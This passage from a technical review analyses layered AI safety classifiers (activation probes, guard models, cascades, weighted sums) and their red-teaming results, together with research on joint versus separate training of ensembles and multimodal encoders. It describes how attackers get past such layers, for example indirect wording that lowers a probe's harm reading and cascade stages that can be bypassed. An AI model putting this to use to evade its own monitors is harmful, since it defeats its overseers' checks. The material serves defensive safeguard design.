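wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ)

The weights concentrate the loss on the tokens the probe scores highest. The probe is therefore penalized little for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, but heavily for a confident flag anywhere in a harmless one. The heavy penalty is appropriate because in use a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer. The averaging keeps one odd token from triggering a block. Leaving out either the weighting or the averaging let more attacks through.

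The probe's training objective is per-layer because the loss depends only on the probe's own output. Training on another guard's scores could have taught the probe that guard's mistakes, but training on labels taken directly from the synthetic data gave similar performance.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They set each classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With the probe, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as good a result as with the guard based on Haiku 4.5 and better than with the smaller guard. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

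Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku guard worked much better than using either alone, whereas averaging the two guards' scores helped only modestly. Cunningham and colleagues explain the difference with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two classifiers rank the same cases. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku guard than between the two guards, even though all three were trained on the same distribution of exchanges. This fits the idea that different cases are hard for different methods, since the probe reads the protected model's activations and the guards read text.

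However, rank correlation is an indirect measure of redundancy, because it covers all the cases, while co-failure concerns only those that score below both thresholds. Two classifiers could rank the easy cases differently and still miss the same hard ones. The success of the averaged score is better evidence that the probe and the guard complement each other. But Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair that let the fewest attacks through on the test set itself, which overstates every pair's performance. The effect is probably small for the probe and the Haiku guard, because equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones.

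Choosing the weights is a very small case of optimizing a joint objective. It adjusts one number to improve the combined output and leaves the layers unchanged, so they can't co-adapt.

### The production system and its red-teaming results

Anthropic's production system combines a cascade with a weighted sum. The probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a guard fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system blocks the exchange if a weighted sum of the probe's and guard's scores is too high. In a month-long shadow deployment, Cunningham and colleagues had the system score real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

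The probe must suffice alone at the first stage, where it has to score nearly every harmful exchange high enough to escalate, because the guard cannot correct a miss there. Once an exchange reaches the second stage, either score can outweigh the other, so an attack that strongly misleads the guard could cancel out a high score from the probe. On ordinary cases, the cascade misses slightly more harmful exchanges than a plain sum. In the example with normal scores, a cascade that escalates 10% of harmless traffic and then applies the sum misses about 35% of harmful cases, against 31% for the sum alone. The cascade would be as exposed as the sum to an attack on one layer.

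Red-teamers attacked all four systems, looking for one strategy that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight, with answers that scored at least half as well as those of a model without safeguards. Rewards were as high as $35,000.

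| System | Combining rule | Computing overhead relative to the first system | Refusals on production traffic | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input guard and output guard | Veto | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | Single layer | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two exchange classifiers | Cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
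| Probe, then probe and guard | Cascade with weighted sum | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The cost saving is large and clear. The production system's refusal rate is also far below the 0.38% that Anthropic published for its first generation. However, Anthropic's later version of the two-guard system had already reached 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

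The ranking by robustness is much less certain. If the production system and the old pair of guards were equally easy to break, their 14 vulnerabilities would still favour the production system by at least this much about 15% of the time. Between the production system and the two-guard cascade, a split as favourable as five to one would occur by chance about half the time. So the red-teaming does not establish that adding the probe made the system harder to break, though the comparison on fixed exchanges suggests that it did.

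The systems also differ in several other ways. The old guards protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems protected Opus 4, and the last protected Sonnet 4.5. Later guards came from newer models. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on every question. Any of these changes could have raised or lowered the number of successful attacks, so the table does not isolate the effect of the combining rule.

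Four attacks on the old pair obtained answers to all eight questions in the required detail, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' estimates. One attack on the exchange classifier also did this, after 100 hours. Nobody in the reward programme succeeded against the last two systems, but experts outside the programme broke the two-guard cascade on all the questions, using automated tools and substantial effort.

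Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. But Karne found that indirect wording lowers the model's internal reading of harm, which is a reason for caution. If indirect wording gets a request past the probe, the production system never passes it to the guard.

### What OpenAI has published about its layers

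OpenAI also places a cascade behind the model's own refusals. The July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, an assistant that browses the web and carries out tasks, describes the cascade used for biology. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model checks whether it belongs to a dangerous category and blocks it if so.

In that card, OpenAI reported results for each layer separately. The model responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from red-teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs, and to 96.9% of prompts resembling the riskiest production traffic. The topic classifier caught 96.0% of biology-related content. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a hard test set, which included jailbreaks that had evaded an earlier version of the monitor.

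These figures cannot be combined into a result for the whole stack, because each layer was tested on different cases, but they illustrate how much the combining rule matters. Two layers with catch rates of 96.0% and 83.8% and independent misses would stop 99.4% of harmful cases under a veto, but only 80.4% in a cascade. A topic classifier could not serve as a veto, since it would block ordinary biology homework. OpenAI wrote that an attacker would have to get past the model's refusals and "all layers of system protection", but an attacker can get through the cascade by getting past either stage.

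Evidence about the whole stack came from attacks on it. The red-teamers with PhDs, who tested an early version of the safeguards, produced 16 submissions that exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The research organisation FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours, each overcoming some layers but not all. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring during the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

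OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains a clearer case of one layer catching what another missed. Persistent expert red-teamers could get the model itself to give harmful answers about biology, but the reasoning monitor identified the high-priority jailbreaks. OpenAI didn't say how many cases there were, so outsiders can't calculate a joint miss rate. The same kind of stack did worse on cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found a single jailbreak in six hours of expert work that succeeded on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

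With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, and described the result as "more than the sum of its parts". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the first stage of the cascade now includes topic classifiers that read activations, as well as one that OpenAI carried over from earlier releases. A flag from any of them sends the content to the reasoning monitor. This veto-like rule means that the first stage misses a case only if all the topic classifiers miss it. Every decision to block still has to pass through the monitor. In some higher-risk uses, another activation classifier can pause an answer while a separate check decides whether to block it.

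OpenAI reported results for GPT-6 Astra's refusals alone and for its two-stage monitor as a unit. Astra refused 98.2% of a fixed set of jailbreaks about severe biological risks, compared with 10.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On cyber jailbreaks, the refusal rate rose from 59.0% to 91.5%. OpenAI's attacking models had designed these prompts to defeat earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates the predecessor's weakness. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not contributed to Astra's training data, so Astra was not simply repeating what it had learned from known attacks.

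SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the model with safeguards switched on. It refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. The tests of refusals and the tests of the protected system again used different cases, so the difference between their results would not show how much the added layers contributed.

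OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers and offline safeguards "to decorrelate our safeguards", so redundancy is the stated purpose of this per-layer training. The card's discussion of safeguards doesn't report a measured correlation, which would show whether the separation worked. Eckhardt and Lee's model gives a reason to measure it, since components built by separate teams can still fail on the same hard cases.

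### A probe and a language model at Google DeepMind

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested layers alone and in combination on the same data, which makes their results easier to interpret. They studied only the detection of cyberattack requests in prompts, so their figures leave out the protected model's refusals and any check on its answers. Their cascade compares the probe's score with two thresholds instead of one. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and immediately flags those that score above the upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model instructed to classify them.

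The probe blocks any prompt it scores as clearly harmful (above the upper threshold), and the language model cannot reverse that decision. As in any cascade, the language model also cannot catch harmful prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold.

Kramár and colleagues compared the classifiers using a weighted average of error rates on several datasets. Error rates on ordinary harmless traffic counted ten times as much as miss rates on attacks, because attacks are rare and blocking ordinary users is undesirable. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the language-model classifier, had 2.04%. A cascade of the two did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Its error was lowest when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, and rose when it sent more. The cascade is clearly cheaper than Flash, but most of the confidence intervals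 overlap, so it may not be more accurate.

The two classifiers have different weaknesses, which may be why combining them helps:

| Type of attack | Missed by the probe alone | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests hidden in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreak techniques | 2.4% | 8.7% |
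| Requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe is better on known jailbreaks and long prompts, and Flash is better on gradual conversations and disguised stories. These are averages for each type of attack, so they don't show whether the two miss the same individual prompts. The main results include only a single weighted error for the cascade, with no count of the prompts that both miss.

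A poor first stage can severely limit a cascade. Another probe in the study, trained only on short prompts, missed 87.9% of the attacks hidden in very long ones. If a cascade used that probe's decision threshold for escalation, Flash would never receive those attacks, although it catches about 94% of them when run on every prompt. A lower threshold would send more of them to Flash, but also more harmless traffic. Kramár and colleagues largely solved the problem by changing how the probe combines its readings across tokens, so that averaging no longer hides a short harmful passage. The probe they selected was also trained without long prompts, but it misses only 3.0% of these attacks.

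## What a shared loss does to the members of an ensemble

Anthropic trained its probe and its guard separately and combined their scores afterwards. A developer could instead train the two together, with a single loss on their combined score. The closest evidence on how this would affect each one comes from ensembles, whose members usually share an architecture and training data.

### How an average can be right when its members are wrong

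When errors cancel in the average, the joint loss is zero however wrong the members are. If the correct output is 1 and two members output 3 and −1, for example, the joint squared error is 0 but the mean individual loss is 4. The difference between the two losses is always the spread of the members around their average, which researchers call diversity:

ensemble loss = mean individual loss − diversity

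(f̄ − y)² = (1/n) Σ (fⱼ − y)² − (1/n) Σ (fⱼ − f̄)²

Here fⱼ is the output of member j, f̄ is the average of the n outputs and y is the correct output. In the example, the equation becomes 0 = 4 − 4. The equation is called the ambiguity decomposition, which Jeffares and colleagues trace to 1994 work on regression. They extend it to any loss that can be differentiated twice, with the spread weighted by the curvature of the loss.

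Training changes each output in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that output. For member j the two objectives give

joint objective: 2(f̄ − y)/n

per-layer objective: 2(fⱼ − y)/n

Once the average is right, the joint gradient is zero for every member, no matter how wrong each one is. The per-layer gradient is 2 for the first member and −2 for the second, so training on the per-layer loss would lower the first output and raise the second until both reach 1.

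The joint gradient can even make a member worse. Suppose the target is 1 and two members output 3 and −2, so their average of 0.5 is too low. Both members receive the same gradient, so if the outputs could move freely, training would raise them to 3.5 and −1.5. The average would then be correct, but the first member would be further from the target than before.

So the joint objective tolerates large errors that cancel. The formula alone doesn't show that training will produce them.

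### The same effect under a veto

Safeguard layers often have a veto, and a similar problem arises there. Suppose that on a particular harmful case layer 1 has a miss probability of m₁ and layer 2 of m₂, and that their misses on that case are independent. The stack then misses the case with probability m₁m₂. The losses, and their gradients with respect to m₂, are

joint: −log(1 − m₁m₂), with gradient m₁ / (1 − m₁m₂)

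layer 2 alone: −log(1 − m₂), with gradient 1 / (1 − m₂)

In a hypothetical stack with m₁ = 0.01 and m₂ = 0.5, layer 2's gradient is about 0.01 under the joint loss and 2 under its own loss. Layer 2 therefore gets about 1/200 of the training signal its own loss would give, because layer 1 already catches the case. *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (2021) derives the same kind of product for networks built from differentiable versions of AND and OR, and reports that the gradient can vanish when a node has more than about a hundred active inputs. A stack has far fewer layers, but a single factor of 0.01 is enough to make the gradient very small.

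On harmless cases, by contrast, each layer gets its full gradient. If the layers wrongly flag a harmless case with probabilities a₁ and a₂, the stack lets it through with probability (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), and the negative logarithm of this product is the sum of a separate loss for each layer. Layer 2 is then fully penalized for flagging harmless cases but barely penalized for missing harmful cases that layer 1 catches. If it can't tell the two apart well, its loss is lowest when it flags nothing.

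The joint loss works much better on cases that layer 1 usually misses. With m₁ = 0.99 and m₂ = 0.5, layer 2 gets 98% of the gradient its own loss would give. A joint veto loss thus trains layer 2 mainly on what layer 1 misses, which can reduce co-failure on the training cases. But layer 2 may never learn to recognise the cases that layer 1 catches, so both layers may fail if an attacker later defeats layer 1 on those cases.

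### Independent and joint training on ImageNet

Jeffares and colleagues compared independent and joint training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They built ensembles of three to ten networks with eight architectures and trained each ensemble from scratch in both ways. Independent training gave more accurate combined predictions for all eight architectures, even though the combined prediction is what joint training optimises. Five ResNet-18 networks classified 68.1% of test images correctly when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly. The gap ranged from 4.2 percentage points for ResNet-34 to 13.6 for SqueezeNet.

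They then trained ensembles on mixtures of the two objectives:

loss = (1 − β) × mean individual loss + β × joint loss

The joint weight β is 0 for independent training and 1 for fully joint training. On two smaller image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, test accuracy was lowest at β = 1.

Jeffares and colleagues attribute this to what they call learner collusion, in which members' errors point in opposite directions and cancel in the average. They looked for three signs of it in regression tasks on tabular data:

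- Diversity stayed low for most values of β but rose steeply as β approached 1, often far above the squared error of the ensemble itself.
- Some members' outputs were too high or too low by a constant amount. Subtracting these constants left the ensemble's predictions unchanged but removed about half of the diversity at β = 1.
- When the researchers dropped a random 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at test time, the error rose sharply for ensembles trained with β near 1 and very little for the others.

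The dropping test is the most relevant to safeguards because it measures how well the system works without some of its parts. It is still milder than many attacks, since an attacker who fools a layer replaces its score in the sum with a misleading one rather than removing it.

If opposing errors cancel only on the training examples, the ensemble should do worse on new ones. On both CIFAR datasets, the gap between test and training loss was larger for joint training. This fits the explanation, although a larger gap could have other causes.

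### When the best mixture lies in between

Four years earlier, Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, had used the same kind of mixture and found that the best joint weight depends on how capable each member is. In one experiment, they trained networks to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes, comparing a single network with 256 tiny networks that had four hidden units each and about the same total number of parameters, 815,000. The single network had an error rate of 10.2%. The tiny networks together had an error rate of 16.3% when trained independently, but 10.3% with a joint weight of 0.95. None of them could do the task well alone, so they gained from learning to work as parts of a larger network.

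Large members showed the opposite pattern. Webb and colleagues trained ensembles of DenseNets, a stronger type of image network, on CIFAR-100, with fewer members where each was larger:

| Joint weight | Error with 16 small DenseNets | Error with 8 medium DenseNets | Error with 4 large DenseNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25.0% | 19.9% | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 23.5% | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.9 | 25.9% | 22.4% | 20.3% |
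| 1 (fully joint) | 29.6% | 25.7% | 22.1% |

A mix of joint and independent training worked best only for the smallest DenseNets. In another series, with 16 convolutional networks per ensemble, the best mix shifted steadily from joint towards independent training as the members grew from 70,000 to 1.2 million parameters.

With fully joint training of large members, one network often learned to do the task well while the rest remained poor at it. Webb and colleagues call this model dominance, and it leaves the ensemble with little redundancy. In their trials, the member with the lowest error after three passes through the training data was also the dominant one at the end.

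They also dropped members at test time. The 256 tiny networks lost accuracy quickly after fully joint training. With a joint weight of 0.99, they were just as accurate when complete, and stayed so even after losing more than half of the members. The squared-error formula suggests why such a small change can matter. When the average is right, the mixed objective gives each member a gradient of

2(1 − β)(fⱼ − y)/n

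At β = 0.99 this is a hundredth of the per-layer gradient, but it always points towards the correct output. At β = 1 it is zero.

### Dropout and the origin of "co-adaptation"

Webb and colleagues compare this robustness to the effect of dropout, which Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2012 to reduce co-adaptation and so improve accuracy on new data. When labelled data are limited, many settings of a network's weights fit the training examples almost perfectly, but most of them do worse on new examples because the feature detectors have become tuned to each other on the training data. On a standard test of handwritten digits, dropout reduced an ordinary network's errors from 160 to about 130, and to about 110 when the researchers also switched off a random fifth of the pixels.

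Dropout keeps the joint loss but changes which units are present, rather than giving each unit its own loss. Safeguard layers could be trained the same way. In the veto example, if training left out layer 1 on half of the cases, the joint loss on those cases would be exactly layer 2's own loss. Layer 2 would then get, on average, about half of the gradient of its own loss instead of 1/200 of it.

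### Language-model ensembles whose members stop learning

Recent work finds the same weakness in language models but gives a different explanation. Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, trained ensembles of eight adapters, small sets of added weights that adjust a frozen language model. The ensemble answered multiple-choice questions by averaging the members' probabilities. Under the joint loss, the weight that an example has in the training of member j is

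rⱼ = pⱼ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

where pⱼ is the probability that member j gives to the correct answer. If one of two members gives it 0.98 and the other 0.02, the second member gets only 2% of the weight, although it has far more to learn. Under the per-layer objective each would get half. Lin and colleagues call this responsibility starvation.

An ensemble based on Llama 3.2-3B reached 78% accuracy with joint training. Yet every member had a worse log loss than uniform guessing, because log loss heavily penalises confident wrong answers. On one benchmark, three of the eight members gave the same answer letter to every question. When the researchers gave the individual loss a weight of 10%, every member became a reasonable predictor and the ensemble's accuracy rose to 86%.

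Jeffares and colleagues attribute the failure of joint training to poor generalisation, but in these experiments joint training already failed on the training data. For the model Qwen3-4B, training on the joint loss alone left that loss at 0.261, compared with 0.020 when the individual loss had 10% of the weight and 0.004 after fully independent training. Training on the joint loss alone therefore reduced it the least. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so small differences mean little, but these are large. The two explanations may each hold in different settings, and in both cases the members perform poorly on their own.

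Lin and colleagues also caution that many optimisers enlarge uniformly small gradients, so a layer with 1/200 of the gradient need not learn 200 times more slowly. This applies to the veto example, but the rescaling doesn't change the relative weight of examples. Harmless traffic would still count for far more in the training of layer 2 than harmful cases that layer 1 catches.

A small weight on the individual loss can work better than either none or a large one. In a small synthetic task, no single member could fit all the data, but two complementary kinds of member could do so together. With pure joint training, 14 of 24 ensembles got stuck in a poor division of the work, and 9 were still stuck after training five times as long. With a weight of 1% on the individual loss, all 24 found the right division. Above roughly 25%, the members converged on the same compromise solution, which is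 bad for redundancy if they then fail on the same cases.

### Joint training that improves the ensemble

Joint training doesn't always harm the combined system. *Joint End-to-End Training of Weighted BP Decoder Ensembles* (Krieg, Bezner and ten Brink, 2026) studied decoders that correct errors in noisy digital messages. Ten decoders process the same message, and the system picks the most likely valid result. One correct decoder is usually enough, much as one layer is enough when any layer can veto. The most successful training rule used each message to update only the decoder that was already closest to decoding it correctly.

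The ensemble then failed less often, and its members' failures overlapped less, but every decoder failed more often when tested alone. Training all ten on the average of their individual losses raised the ensemble's error rate. Krieg and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between the number of decoding steps in training and in testing caused part of the trouble with longer training, so the per-layer objective may not be the only cause. The decoders also started almost identical and had only 256 adjustable weights each, which makes them more like Webb's tiny networks than like language models.

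A safeguard developer might want layers that rarely all fail together and that can also substitute for one another. In this result, joint training improved the decoders on the first property but made them worse on the second. Noise in a communication channel doesn't adapt to the decoders, but an attacker who has defeated one specialised layer can send more of the cases that only that layer used to catch.

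Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, dispute the account of learner collusion. They trained a network to recognise speech sounds and words from brain recordings, averaging its scores over 10 or 100 recordings of the same item before computing the loss. This method did best in six of seven settings. For speech sounds with 100 recordings, it reached a class-averaged accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 11.3% for training on single recordings and averaging the predictions afterwards. In the seventh setting, imagined digits, it reached 41.8%, and averaging afterwards reached 52.6%.

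Özdogan and colleagues point out that if opposing errors leave the joint loss unchanged, every increase in diversity comes with an equal increase in the mean individual loss. It follows from the decomposition that the joint objective rewards neither such errors nor diversity itself, but it may still fail to remove the errors. The experiment also uses one network to process every recording, so it has no separate members that could consistently err in opposite directions. Accuracy on single recordings improved for speech sounds but fell for words, so even here the joint loss sometimes made the parts less useful alone.

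Other work also limits how far the finding generalises. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus* (2026) tested whether gradients passing through the ensemble's prediction caused learner collusion, and found no significant difference when it blocked them. *TabM* (2024) shows that individual losses don't guarantee strong members. Its 32 members share most of their weights and train on the mean of their individual losses. Even the best member is no better alone than a simple network, though the average of their predictions is much better.

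### Which conditions hold in safeguard stacks

These results transfer to safeguards only if developers train the layers through their combined output. Gradient training requires a combining rule whose output changes smoothly with each layer's score. Webb and colleagues note that a majority vote rules out gradient training. A veto or a cascade with fixed thresholds does too. A developer would have to replace the threshold with a smooth approximation, such as the product of miss probabilities.

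A weighted sum needs no such change. Cunningham and colleagues add 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the guard's. Suppose a developer trained both layers through this sum with cross-entropy, and on a harmful exchange the guard gave a confident score of 10 while the probe gave an undecided 0. The sum would be 4.5, or a 98.9% probability that the exchange is harmful, and the probe would get about 1/80 of the gradient that its own loss would give. This too is only an illustration, since Anthropic did not train the layers this way.

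Anthropic's published design therefore has no shared loss. In the earlier cascade of two guards, Anthropic even set the second guard's threshold as if that guard would work alone. However, it chose the weights of the sum by the combined result. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, studied a similar mix of separate training and joint tuning. They trained members individually but chose settings such as the stopping point by the performance of the whole ensemble. This generally worked as well as or better than choosing the settings for each member. Developers can thus train members separately and still judge the ensemble as a whole. A stopping point that suits the ensemble may be slightly worse for each member, so developers would also need to test the layers alone.

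Safeguard layers are also less alike than ensemble members. A probe and a guard differ greatly in size and input, so the results for identical networks don't predict how either would change. Joint training could be riskier as a result, because a capable guard would leave a weak probe with little to correct. However, Lin and colleagues found that ensembles built on more capable language models needed less weight on the individual loss. Guards usually start from capable language models, which may protect them from starvation, but a probe starts with no ability to recognise harm.

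If developers train layers jointly, the ensemble results support keeping a loss on each layer's own output. Giving that loss a weight of 1% was enough for Webb's tiny networks, and 10% worked well for most of Lin's language models, though the least capable model needed more. These results come from ordinary test data, but attackers look for the weakest layer, so a weight that preserves accuracy on ordinary traffic may still leave a layer too weak to stop an attack alone.

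## What joint training does to models with several input types

Safeguard layers often read different things, such as a prompt, an answer or the protected model's activations. Models that combine several types of input resemble a safeguard stack in this respect more than ensembles do, because ensemble members usually receive the same data. For example, a model that recognises emotions in film clips from sound and video usually has a separate network, called an encoder, for each input type, or modality. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called features, and a small classifier reads both lists and names the emotion. Researchers call this design late fusion. Training normally uses a joint objective, a single loss on the classifier's answer.

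When a model is trained jointly on sound and video to recognize emotion, often one encoder learns the task and the other learns little. The model may then fail when it loses the stronger encoder's input, even if the remaining input is enough to identify the emotion.

### How the faster input starves the slower one

Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, write an encoder's gradient as a product of three rates of change:

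(loss per change in the answer) × (answer per change in the features) × (features per change in the encoder's weights)

The first factor is the same for every encoder and, as in ensembles, approaches zero once the combined answer is right.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions by adding a sound score and a video score, with a positive total meaning yes. Each score is a weight times a signal. The sound signal is 3 for yes and −3 for no, and the video signal is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each signal identifies the answer perfectly, but the sound signal is stronger. Both weights start at zero, and training uses cross-entropy.

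Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its signal, so the weight on sound grows three times as fast as the weight on video. The sound score is that weight times a signal that is also three times as large, so it grows nine times as fast as the video score. When the two scores add up to 5, the model gives the right answer a probability of 99.3% and training has almost stopped. Sound supplies 4.5 of the 5 and video only 0.5, so with video alone the model would give the right answer a probability of only 62%.

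If the video encoder had trained alone, its score would have risen to 5. Under the joint loss, its score would reach 5 only when the total reached 50. By then the shared factor would be about 10⁻²², so more training doesn't help in practice.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) describe the greedy learner hypothesis in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*. It holds that a network comes to rely on the input it can learn from fastest and does not go on to learn from the others. *Mitigating Sample-Level Imbalance via Probabilistic Separation for Adaptive Multimodal Fusion* (2025) shows this pattern in a model's training curves, where the audio branch's loss gradually converged while the video branch's loss stayed high.

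### A proof that encoders compete

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that chance can also determine which input prevails, whereas in the earlier example the stronger signal always does. Their simplified classification task has K classes and two inputs. Each class has its own pattern in each input, and an example usually contains a strong pattern from its own class and some patterns from others. In a small share of examples (μ₁ for one input and μ₂ for the other), the correct pattern is weaker than the wrong ones, so that input is insufficient to identify the class. Each input has a one-layer encoder, the model adds the encoders' outputs, and the final classifier is fixed. Training starts from small random weights.

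An encoder trained alone learns every class and makes almost all its errors on the insufficient examples, so its error rate is about μ₁ or μ₂. Joint training also gets every training example right, but for each class only one encoder learns the pattern. The joint model's error rate on new examples is approximately

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each input wins, which add up to about 1. If μ₁ is 1%, μ₂ is 5% and the better input wins 70% of the time, the joint model errs on 2.2% of examples, more than twice as many as the better encoder alone. If the two inputs were insufficient independently of each other, both would be insufficient in only 0.05% of examples. A model that made full use of both could come much closer to that figure.

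The proof traces the outcome to the start of training. Near zero, the encoders' activation function is a power of at least three, so the strength with which an encoder has learned a pattern grows in proportion to its square or a higher power. Suppose two encoders start at 0.010 and 0.009 and grow at a rate equal to their square. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached only 0.08. The loss then starts to fall because the first encoder is producing correct answers, and the second stays near its starting level. In separate training, the loss would have stayed high until the slower encoder had also learned the pattern. Even an input with a much weaker signal has some chance of being the one whose pattern is learned first.

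The theorem applies when there are many classes and the encoders start from random weights, so it does not cover pretrained encoders. It guarantees only that the losing encoder's error rate is at least 1/K, the rate for an encoder that misses one class entirely and recognises all the rest. Huang and colleagues' experiment, which classified items from images and text, gives some evidence that the error can be larger. The image encoder from the joint model had zero accuracy on classes such as "fabric" and "business", although a separately trained image network could recognise some of these items.

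### What the encoders can do alone

*What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* (Wang, Tran and Feiszli, 2019) showed that an extra input can make a model worse. On Kinetics, a collection of videos showing 400 human actions, a network that saw only the picture was right 72.6% of the time. Adding sound and training jointly lowered this to 71.4%, and adding both sound and optical flow (a map of how each part of the picture moves) lowered it to 70.0%. A joint model could match the picture network by ignoring the other inputs, but training failed to find that solution. The joint model of picture and sound had a lower training error than the picture network but a higher error on new videos, which Wang and colleagues attribute to inputs that overfit at different rates.

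These comparisons don't show which encoder is at fault. Wu and colleagues measured each input's contribution in networks with two branches that exchange information at several layers. They cut a branch off from the other input by replacing the incoming information with its average over the training data, then measured the relative drop in that branch's accuracy. One network, which recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth images, in effect did not use the colour video. Its colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth information, while its depth branch lost 1% without the colour information.

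This happened even though each branch had its own loss. The colour branch could lower its loss by using the depth branch's signals, which was easier than learning to interpret the colour video. A per-layer objective therefore trains a layer to work alone only if that layer has no access to the other layers' signals.

Wu and colleagues also trained networks on two identical copies of one input. The networks still relied more on one copy than the other, with each copy favoured in about half of the training runs. Redundancy in the data therefore does not ensure that the trained model will use it.

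### A separate loss for each input

The most direct remedy is to attach a small classifier to each encoder and add its loss to the joint one. *MMPareto* (Wei and Hu, 2024) compared this and other remedies on CREMA-D, a set of clips in which actors express six emotions. Wei and Hu tested the encoders of a model trained with one joint loss by freezing each encoder and training a new classifier on its features.

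| Training method | Sound and video | Sound encoder alone | Video encoder alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint loss | 66.1% | 59.3% | 36.6% |
| One joint loss, with the dominant encoder slowed down | 69.2% | 57.0% | 40.1% |
| Joint loss plus a loss for each input | 71.1% | 63.4% | 51.3% |
| MMPareto | 75.1% | 65.5% | 55.2% |
| Encoders trained separately, then fine-tuned together | 71.5% | 60.1% | 60.2% |
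| Each encoder trained separately, never combined | – | 61.7% | 56.1% |

Joint training lowered the video encoder's score by almost 20 percentage points and the sound encoder's by about 2. Adding a separate training loss for each input recovered three quarters of the video encoder's drop and also improved the combined answer. Slowing the dominant encoder's training, a popular alternative, helped the video encoder much less and made the sound encoder worse. On a second dataset, Kinetics Sounds, the added losses recovered only about a third of the video encoder's drop.

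The recovery is incomplete partly because the two losses can favor conflicting changes to an encoder's weights. Suppose an encoder has two weights, and the gradient is (1, 0) for the joint loss and (−2, 2) for the encoder's own loss. Training subtracts a small multiple of their sum, (−1, 2), from the weights. This lowers the encoder's own loss but raises the joint loss, because the first weight increases. Wei and Hu found such conflicts in real training, often early on.

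Wei and Hu's algorithm, MMPareto, adds the two gradients when they agree. When they conflict, it takes their shortest weighted average, which in the example is 10/13 of the joint gradient plus 3/13 of the other, or about (0.31, 0.46). A small step against this average lowers both losses. The average is shorter than the sum of the gradients, so MMPareto stretches it to the same length. Without the stretching, the method did worse than adding the gradients. Wei and Hu attribute this to a loss of the random noise that helps training find solutions that generalise. MMPareto also lengthens every step by half, so resolving conflicts may not account for the whole improvement.

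Wei and Hu report that MMPareto produced a better sound encoder than training one alone, but later work has not always reproduced this. In the CREMA-D experiment of *Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2025), both encoders did worse under MMPareto than when trained separately. Vo and colleagues reran several remedies with the same encoders and settings, and found that MMPareto raised combined accuracy on CREMA-D from 61.6% to 65.5% but lowered it on Kinetics Sounds from 79.1% to 78.2%. In their version of Kinetics Sounds, the two encoders were almost equally good after ordinary joint training, so MMPareto had little imbalance to correct.

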